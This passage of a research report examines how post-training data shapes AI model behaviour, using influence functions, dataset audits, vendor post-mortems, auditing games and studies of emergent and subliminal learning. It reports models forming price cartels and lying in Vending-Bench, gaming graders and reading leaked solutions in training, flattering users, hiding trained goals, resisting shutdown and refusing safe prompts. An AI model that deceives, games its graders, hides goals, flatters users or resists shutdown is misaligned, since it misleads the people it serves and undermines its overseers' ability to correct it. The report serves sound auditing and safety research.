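- **H⁻¹** corrects for the fact that training can move the weights more easily in some directions than in others. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

A positive score means that giving the example more weight is predicted to strengthen the behaviour. For classic RLHF, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju calculated each preference pair's influence on the reward model but did not trace how the rewards then affected the finished model.

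Influence scores can also depend too heavily on wording. *Concept Influence* (2026) addresses this by measuring how each training example affects an internal direction that represents a concept, rather than how it affects one particular answer.

Goodfire's method uses internal activations instead. It takes a prompt that two checkpoints answer differently and subtracts the average activation for the earlier checkpoint's answer from the average for the later one's. For each training pair, it subtracts the average for the rejected answer from the average for the chosen one. It then ranks the pairs by how closely the direction of their difference matches that of the difference between the checkpoints' answers.

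A ranking alone doesn't prove that the top training examples caused a behaviour. To test whether they did, researchers remove them, retrain from the same checkpoint, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Goodfire's ranking passed this test for one harmful behaviour, but other rankings have failed it.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5 per cent of the SFT examples for each of four models, based on the examples' estimated effect on whether the model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting answers in random examples. The influence scores were therefore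 useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of the original examples.

Rosser and Lee approximated Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning with 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours. For most of them, deleting the examples chosen by any attribution method worked no better than deleting examples at random. Refusal was the main exception. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10 per cent ranked highest for this behaviour didn't make the model use such wording less. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model already had most of the seven behaviours and that almost any assistant data brings them out. If so, there may be no small set of responsible examples for an auditor to find.

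### How a training recipe changed which posters a model believes

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, October 2026) comb ​ines several of these methods in a study of fact-checking, to test whether post-training makes models more likely to doubt people in lower-status jobs. Social media users now ask chatbots whether posts are true, and the chatbot may see who wrote them.

The researchers took claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated and attributed them to invented posters, whose age, gender, origin, education, job and other details varied at random. A claim about slot machines, for example, might come from a line cook or an accountant. Each model had to say whether the claim was true or false. The researchers compared the probabilities of the words "true" and "false", so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer. The "job gap" is how much more strongly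 a model leans towards "false" when the same claim comes from someone with a lower-status job.

They tested the base and finished versions of six model families on 1,792 claims. The job gap clearly increased in only two, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 32B. Ai2 trained both with versions of its open Tülu 3 recipe.

The most informative comparison is between Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which start from the same base model. The gap grew by 0.021 with Ai2's post-training recipe, used for Tülu 3, and changed by −0.002 with Meta's, so the difference must come from the recipes. These figures are in probit units, in which 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when a model is evenly split between true and false. OLMo 2 has a different base model but shares post-training data with Tülu 3, and its gap grew by 0.023.

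The gap grew by 0.011 and 0.012 in two of the remaining three families, about half as much as in Tülu 3. These increases were too uncertain to show that those families' recipes had an effect, but they don't rule one out.

### Whether the model noticed the job or read it differently

AlDahoul and Zaki then examined the internal activity of OLMo 2 32B at four stages. They gave the model sets of profiles that differed only in the job and averaged the difference in activity between lower-status and higher-status jobs. They could add this average, a "status direction", to the model's activity to see how its answer changed.

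A probe could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage, so post-training hadn't made that information easier to detect. A probe could identify the poster's star sign just as well, so the presence of information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Post-training did change the effect of the status direction. Shifting the activations towards lower status made "true" more likely in the base model but "false" more likely after SFT.

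The answers changed in the same way. The job gap was −0.009 in the base model, a slight leniency towards lower-status posters. It rose to +0.010 after SFT and ended at +0.014. The researchers had found this pattern in an exploratory run, then committed to their predictions and confirmed them on 400 new claims.

The effect is very small, at less than one percentage point in the comparison of six families. Estimates for OLMo 2 fell from 0.043 in the first run to 0.033 and then 0.023 in later ones. Only about 2 per cent of matched profiles led to different verdicts. Those verdicts favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points in the base model and were about evenly balanced after training, so the change in verdicts reflects lost leniency towards these posters more than added suspicion of them.

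The SFT data is public, but searching it didn't reveal the cause. Among 866,138 conversations, lower-status jobs appeared in 0.43 per cent of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.11 per cent. Claims attributed to someone with a named job were very rare, and no source consistently paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. AlDahoul and Zaki think the cause is spread across the data. They haven't yet retrained the model without the suspect examples, which would be the decisive test.

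### Three ways to find a bias that isn't there

Training can also change how a model reacts to details that have nothing to do with truth. The profiles included a favourite colour, star sign, season and pet, and AlDahoul and Zaki measured how much the model's reactions to these changed between checkpoints. In one case, training shifted the reaction to a colour emoji by 0.029, which was as large as the job effect. So they widened the margin of error for the job gap by the typical size of this drift, and counted an effect only if it was still above zero with the wider margin.

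Another false result came from adjusting for accuracy. Post-training made the models better at separating true claims from false ones, so the researchers at first multiplied the base model's job gap by that improvement before subtracting it. Suppose the gap is −0.04 both before and after training, and the model becomes 2.5 times better at the task. The adjusted change is −0.04 − (2.5 × −0.04), or +0.06, although the gap has not changed. An adjustment like this made a 7-billion-parameter model appear to have a job effect of 0.069, when the raw change was 0.011 and disappeared on new claims.

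Some models couldn't do the task but still produced plausible numbers. Of the 11 models the researchers tried, five failed basic checks. Two could barely tell true claims from false ones, and one put 3 per cent or less of its probability on the words "true" and "false" after training. Every model also had to show more doubt about a poster with two earlier false posts. Gemma 3 27B failed one version of that test, so the researchers excluded it from their conclusions.

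### What remains hidden in commercial models

AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None rated claims as less credible when the poster had lower status, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them as slightly more credible. Token probabilities weren't available for six of the models, so the researchers asked those six to rate each claim from 0 to 100, a less direct measure.

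The researchers couldn't attribute any of these results to training because the base checkpoints are unavailable. A commercial model may show no job gap because its base model had none or because post-training removed it.

The table shows the access that each method requires.

| Method | Access required | Where outsiders have that access |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers and score them | Ability to query the base and post-trained models | Open-weight models with a base checkpoint, such as Gemma 3 |
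| Compare the probability of a fixed text | Token probabilities from both models | Open-weight models with a base checkpoint |
| Compare internal representations | Weights of both models | Open-weight models with a base checkpoint |
| Read the rejected answers | Preference pairs, but no access to the model | Models with open preference data, such as Olmo 3 |
| Attribute a change to training examples | Training data and model weights, plus the computing power to retrain as a check | Fully open models, such as Olmo 3 |

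## Cases in which the data explained the behaviour

Few unwelcome behaviours have been publicly traced to post-training. Outsiders have done this with one public dataset by reading its records and training small models on them. Only the developers can do the same for commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each explained faults in their models, but only after those models had reached users.

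### What "harmless" meant in Anthropic's public data

Developers had used Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset to train more than 200 models by the time Chehbouni and colleagues audited it in 2024. The auditors knew of no earlier outside audit of any preference dataset.

Anthropic collected the two parts of the data differently. For the helpful part, about 73 per cent of the total, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and picked the better of two replies, weighing quality, thoroughness and accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and then marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic told them to judge only harmfulness, which it left undefined because it wanted varied examples.

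The auditors developed their categories using 400 of the harmless conversations, then rated a random 10 per cent of about 42,000 conversations. They accepted each crowdworker's idea of what was harmful and checked only how the model had responded. Most of the preferred responses either failed to answer or were harmful. In practice, "harmless" meant "less harmful than the other response", so a row of punctuation marks could be the preferred response. The auditors rated each conversation only once, so it is unclear how often other readers would have disagreed with them.

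The requests varied just as much. One crowdworker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset has no severity labels, so training gives a pair about soup the same weight as a pair about violence.

To see what models learn from this material, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older base models that had little or no safety training. They used SFT on the preferred answers, followed by DPO. One version of each model used only the helpful part of the data, another used all of it, and a third left out every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that a cautious model may wrongly refuse.

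| Base model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
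| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models learned from the harmless data to refuse about half of the unsafe prompts, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Many of the new answers were apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 per cent after training on the helpful part alone. The auditors think the models were copying the failed answers that crowdworkers had preferred to toxic ones. Their software detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it may have counted some confused answers as refusals.

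### Refusals that depended on the group named

"Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset, among attempts to provoke abuse, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpful part. A model could learn from this to associate some groups with danger.

Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each of 50 identity terms in turn, which made 2,500 prompts. They sampled 25 answers to each. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92 per cent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30 per cent of those with the term "young" and 20 per cent of those with "older".

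When the auditors left conversations with identity terms out of the training data, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost every group. This is better evidence than a count of words, because the auditors changed the data and saw the behaviour change. But removing those conversations also left the models with less safety training, and they refused fewer unsafe prompts too. GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell by 31 per cent and its refusals of unsafe ones by 20 per cent, which suggests that the identity terms had some effect beyond the loss of safety training. Pythia's refusals of safe XSTest prompts, however, rose slightly. Removing the same number of conversations at random would help to separate the effect of the identity terms from the effect of less safety training.

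Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset, and half of them described a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The auditors argue that some of the lost helpfulness comes from poor data. For example, a model may refuse a safe question because it mentions Hispanic people, which does not make the model safer.

Anyone could have found these problems from the day Anthropic released the data. The findings apply to the models the auditors trained and are a warning to other developers who used the same records. They don't show whether any Claude model learned the same associations, because Anthropic doesn't publish the preference data for its products.

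### Five effects of the same data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used the same dataset in their study for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Besides the tests of toxicity and stereotypes described earlier, they measured whether training changed the four models' moral judgment, truthfulness and handling of private information. The table shows the changes from before post-training, averaged over the four models and over DPO and classic RLHF.

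| Subject | What the test measured | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest toxicity score in five continuations of a prompt | No clear change | None |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Rose 150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Failure to recognise 983 immoral acts as wrong | Fell 31% | SFT, then DPO or RLHF |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Fell 25% | SFT |
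| Privacy | Disclosure of information the user had asked it to protect | Rose 12% | DPO or RLHF |

In the privacy test, the user gave the model personal information, stressed that it was confidential and then asked for it. Li and colleagues suggest that the pairs on helpfulness taught the models to comply with the latest request. They similarly attribute the rise in stereotypes to a habit of agreeing with the user.

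That habit may also account for the one clear improvement, which was in ethics. The researchers asked the models whether each of 983 acts was against human morality, and the right answer was always yes. In the test of stereotypes, a yes always counted as bias. A model that had learned to say yes more often would have scored as better at ethics and more biased, even if its moral judgment hadn't changed. Adding some innocent acts to the ethics test would have shown whether this happened.

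The comparison before and after training is good evidence that this data, with these training methods, changed the models. It is harder to say which pairs were responsible. Li and colleagues estimated each pair's influence on a change and combined the estimates into one score for each stage of training:

contribution = −average of (influence of a pair / largest influence of any pair, ignoring its sign)

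Their influence measure is negative for pairs that push the model towards the observed change, so the minus sign makes those pairs count as positive. The score runs from −1 to 1. For Llama 7B, the highest score at the SFT stage was 0.115, for stereotypes. For Pythia 6.9B, the highest score at the DPO stage was 0.124, for privacy. These are the stages at which the two problems grew most. But all the scores are low, and a few are slightly negative. Li and colleagues say a low score usually means that a small number of pairs caused most of the change.

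The researchers also checked the scores of pairs that looked harmful to a human reader. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and the preferred answer begins "Some stereotypes are well-founded, others are not." In another, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the preferred answer recommends malware. The second pair had negative scores for ethics, so it worked against the general improvement. The scores were mostly what the researchers expected. They suggest using such scores to remove harmful pairs before training, but they don't report retraining a model without those pairs, so this part of the explanation is still an estimate.

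### The business training that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has publicly described one kind of training that made a commercial model less honest. Some of the evidence came from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and manages stock, and its score is its final bank balance.

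Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to set a competitor's prices, all to make money in the company's tests. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other behaviour.

According to its system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

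The new model was more honest but earned less. Anthropic reports results for both models at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 final balance | Opus 4.8 final balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

Anthropic blames Opus 4.8's lower earnings on scams and poor negotiation, and Andon Labs saw both. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The abandoned training was meant to teach both avoiding scams and negotiating.

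But the lost training may not explain the whole gap at maximum effort. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at that setting as Opus 4.7. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so Opus 4.8 had to condense its earlier work more than twice as often and probably lost more details. If so, the 27 per cent gap at high effort is a better measure of the effect of dropping the training, though the two models may differ in other ways.

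Outsiders also can't check how much of the dishonesty the training caused. Anthropic says only that the training "contributed", and doesn't describe the training tasks or the experiment that identified them. Andon Labs had seen similar deception in the earlier Opus 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that model had the same training. It is also unclear how deep the improvement went. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons.

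The deception soon returned. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, had told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 joined price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

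When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. The later results could mean that this training failed, that Anthropic brought back something like the old training, or that the dishonesty had another source. Andon Labs could measure every model's behaviour without the training data, but it would need that data, or a detailed account from Anthropic, to know which explanation is right.

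### Anthropic's review of its training transcripts

Anthropic also looks for problems while a model is still in training. It reviews transcripts of the model's reasoning and actions during reinforcement learning.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Using Opus 4.7 is a possible weakness, since Anthropic had just traced that model's dishonesty to its training. If it left something out of a summary, the researchers might never have opened the full transcript.

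The main finding was that Opus 4.8 reasoned about its graders more than earlier models had. In roughly 0.1 per cent of training episodes, it reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. It sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked out the scoring formula from a published baseline and aimed for a high score, or submitted an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong.

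The review also found that the model had recovered reference solutions from old files the task designers had left accessible. The review found no clear deception except in attempts to solve the task the model had been given, and no sign of coherent hidden goals.

Anthropic calls the speculation about graders the most concerning trend in the training of Opus 4.8, because the model may prioritise appearing to succeed over succeeding. The company found no matching rise in bad behaviour outside training. It used another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of this assessment with internal discussions. The resulting criticism was that Anthropic had not tested specifically for attempts to game training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

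This review of Opus 4.8's training data took place before release, so it could warn Anthropic about what to test for, but it did not identify a cause. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks or rewards encouraged the model to think about graders, and outsiders have only its summary of the transcripts. Another of Anthropic's system cards also has a section on training-data review.

### The feedback behind a flattering GPT-4o

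OpenAI took much less time to explain a better-known fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

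OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, a week after the update had reached everyone. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed it in a post with the same title, recalling that he had criticised the first account as "relatively thin".

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

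OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, so this example of how such a change can work is invented. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model could answer frankly or flatteringly. Each answer's total reward is the weighted sum of a primary score and a user-feedback score.

| Answer | Primary score | User-feedback score | Total with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 |
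|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank answer under the first set of weights and the flattering answer under the second, although each answer's scores stay the same. Someone who read the ratings would find only users' sincere opinions. To foresee the effect, they would also need to know how much weight OpenAI gave those opinions.

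Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its automated tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it based on that result. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem, so flattery could raise the model's score in both training and testing.

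OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says each change may have played a part. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the user ratings, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

Users could recognise the flattery within days, but they had little chance of finding its cause. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, treat it as a reason to block a release, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

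### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional feature.

The first clue came from users who complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

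Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern.

OpenAI then examined the training. For the same task, it compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers that didn't, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

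That still didn't explain why the creatures appeared when users hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only with those instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the situation in which the model learned it. According to OpenAI, later training could then reinforce the habit. The model writes more answers about goblins, some become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

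This explanation is fuller than the one OpenAI gave for GPT-4o because it identifies a particular reward, shows which answers that reward favoured and traces the habit into later training data. A comparison between two models that differed only in the Nerdy reward would strengthen it further.

An outsider with the fine-tuning data could have found the mentions of goblins with a word search, but only after deciding to look for them. They couldn't have identified the reward that started the habit from the examples alone. A word search can also mislead. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

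OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and staff who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them and published a command that lets users run Codex without it.

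## How much auditors learn from reading training data

OpenAI found goblins in its fine-tuning data with a word search because its staff already knew what to look for. An outside auditor may have to read the data first and guess what a model would learn from it, which is much harder. In a test published in November 2026, machine-learning researchers who read small datasets did only a little better than chance at naming the datasets' effects. Auditors tend to do better when they can also question the model or look inside it.

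### The auditing game

The best-known evidence for giving auditors training data comes from a game Anthropic ran in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of researchers to uncover it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that could only query the model failed, while a team with the model's weights and training data found the goal.

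This is weaker evidence for opening the training data than it may seem. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Also, only one team had to rely on queries. If all four teams had been equally likely to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that the single team to fail was that one.

Some of the techniques in the study needed no training data. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two of them. One has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, and the other has it continue plain text without the chat format. A model that has learned to hide something when replying as the assistant may reveal it under either technique.

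Anthropic later set the same challenge for AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internals and search its training data by meaning. In one example, the agent saw signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

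The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that the data search and the tools for examining the model's internals were both key to finding the goal. The data therefore helped, but most attempts failed even with it. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

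Auditors can also find a good deal without the data. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access named the behaviour within ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. With its best tool, which had a helper model write many passages for the target to complete, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best tools that only queried them. The investigator could not search the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped.

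The investigator sometimes had good evidence but failed to use it. It didn't use a helpful tool, couldn't tell important results from irrelevant ones, or never formed a hypothesis from the results. Someone searching millions of training records could easily have the same trouble.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also learn something much more general than any record contains, which makes it harder to audit from the data alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model, GPT-4o, also suggested violence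 as a way to make quick money.

A programmer reading those examples would notice the security flaws and might predict that the model would write unsafe code. But the examples don't mention dictators, so the programmer would have little reason to predict that the model would praise them. In a second dataset, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, and the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. An auditor who read only the code, and not the requests for it, would have judged the two datasets equally dangerous.

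Researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, on harmless tasks that let them cheat, and even on expressions of unpopular tastes. One dataset of such tastes includes a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

The format of the records matters as well as their content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. With the same content, the code versions caused 52.5 per cent less misbehaviour on average than the advice versions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the apparent recovery of misaligned models after training on a few good examples was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models no longer recovered quickly and instead went through repeated cycles of misalignment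 and realignment.

The same data can also affect two models very differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

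If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the score would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average score across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079. Scores had no clear relationship with model size.

Some of that range may come from the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-ons rather than the full models, and in Qwen3.8-27B the add-ons reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. They trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. Even so, an auditor who had all 13 datasets but didn't know the model or the training method couldn't have predicted the result.

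In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that an auditor often can't determine how a system behaves from its data alone, because the same data can produce many different models, depending on the model's design and training procedure. They still see value in examining how a company collects, cleans and balances its data.

Auditors also have no agreed theory of which records to worry about. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes the effect to a bad "persona" already present in the model. Blocking the corresponding internal pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Li and colleagues doubt that one pattern explains every case. When they identified a misalignment pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model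 behaved worse. Domingues and colleagues point out that each theory is based on a different mix of data, models and training methods, so researchers can't yet test the theories against one another.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Insecure code at least looks suspicious, but the records in subliminal learning look meaningless. A "teacher" model with some trait generates text on an unrelated subject, and a "student" model picks up the trait by training on that text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the example of a teacher instructed that its favourite colour is emerald and then asked for lists of random integers. A student trained only on the integers is then more likely to name emerald as its favourite colour.

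Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, found it when teacher and student were copies of the same model but not when they had started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary. If it were, auditors could worry less about data generated by an unrelated model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't necessary. They gave small base models a preference for an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained student models on the sequences. They compared each student with control models trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of runs in which the student favoured the animal more than any control did, and the typical size of the rise in those runs.

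| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore did occur between different models, but it was usually far weaker. The figures may not apply to commercial models, because most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters and the longer training that strengthened the effect also made the students worse at ordinary text.

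In some cases, an auditor could detect part of the signal by counting how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. In the Pythia models, the random sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In four OLMo models they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so most of the effect there must have depended on the order or context of the numbers. To use such counts, an auditor would already have to suspect the numbers and would need numbers from an unbiased teacher for comparison.

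An auditor would have had even less to read in another of their experiments. The student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers screened the text for the animal and related words, yet the student still acquired the preference. An auditor who received only that text would see what the student wrote, but not the teacher's probabilities used to train it. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, called on-policy distillation, in post-training.

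These results give auditors another reason to find out which models wrote a dataset. Tang and colleagues argue that understanding what a teacher model passes on also requires examining that model's own training data, because teachers with similar preferences differed in how strongly they transmitted them.

### Whether experts can foresee the effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people can predict what a dataset will do. It presents 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways the records don't suggest. AI judges rated many of them as natural as real post-training data. The effects cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth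 century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

The human test used 64 of the datasets. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read eight of them, plus an easy one to check that they were paying attention, and chose the effect from a list of the eight behaviours. They saw ten of the about 150 examples in each dataset and could open the rest.

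| Who guessed | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was selected for |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 86% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues had planned to use the stricter scoring in the last column. After the test, they found that many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, so they counted any of those behaviours as a correct answer. A random choice would therefore be right half the time.

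The broader scoring has a weakness, because 67 per cent of the datasets in the test made models resist shutdown more often. Someone who gave that answer every time without reading the data would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. This effect also accounts for most of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores. But the stricter scoring is unfair because it marks readers wrong for naming a real effect. On either measure, the researchers beat chance by a modest margin and the AI model did much better.

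An actual audit would be harder in one respect, because the auditor would have no list containing the right answer. When AI models had to write their own predictions, with four guesses per dataset, none of the guesses matched for 19 per cent of the datasets. But an auditor would have more time. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and had no trained model to question, so the test measures quick reading rather than everything an auditor could do with the data.

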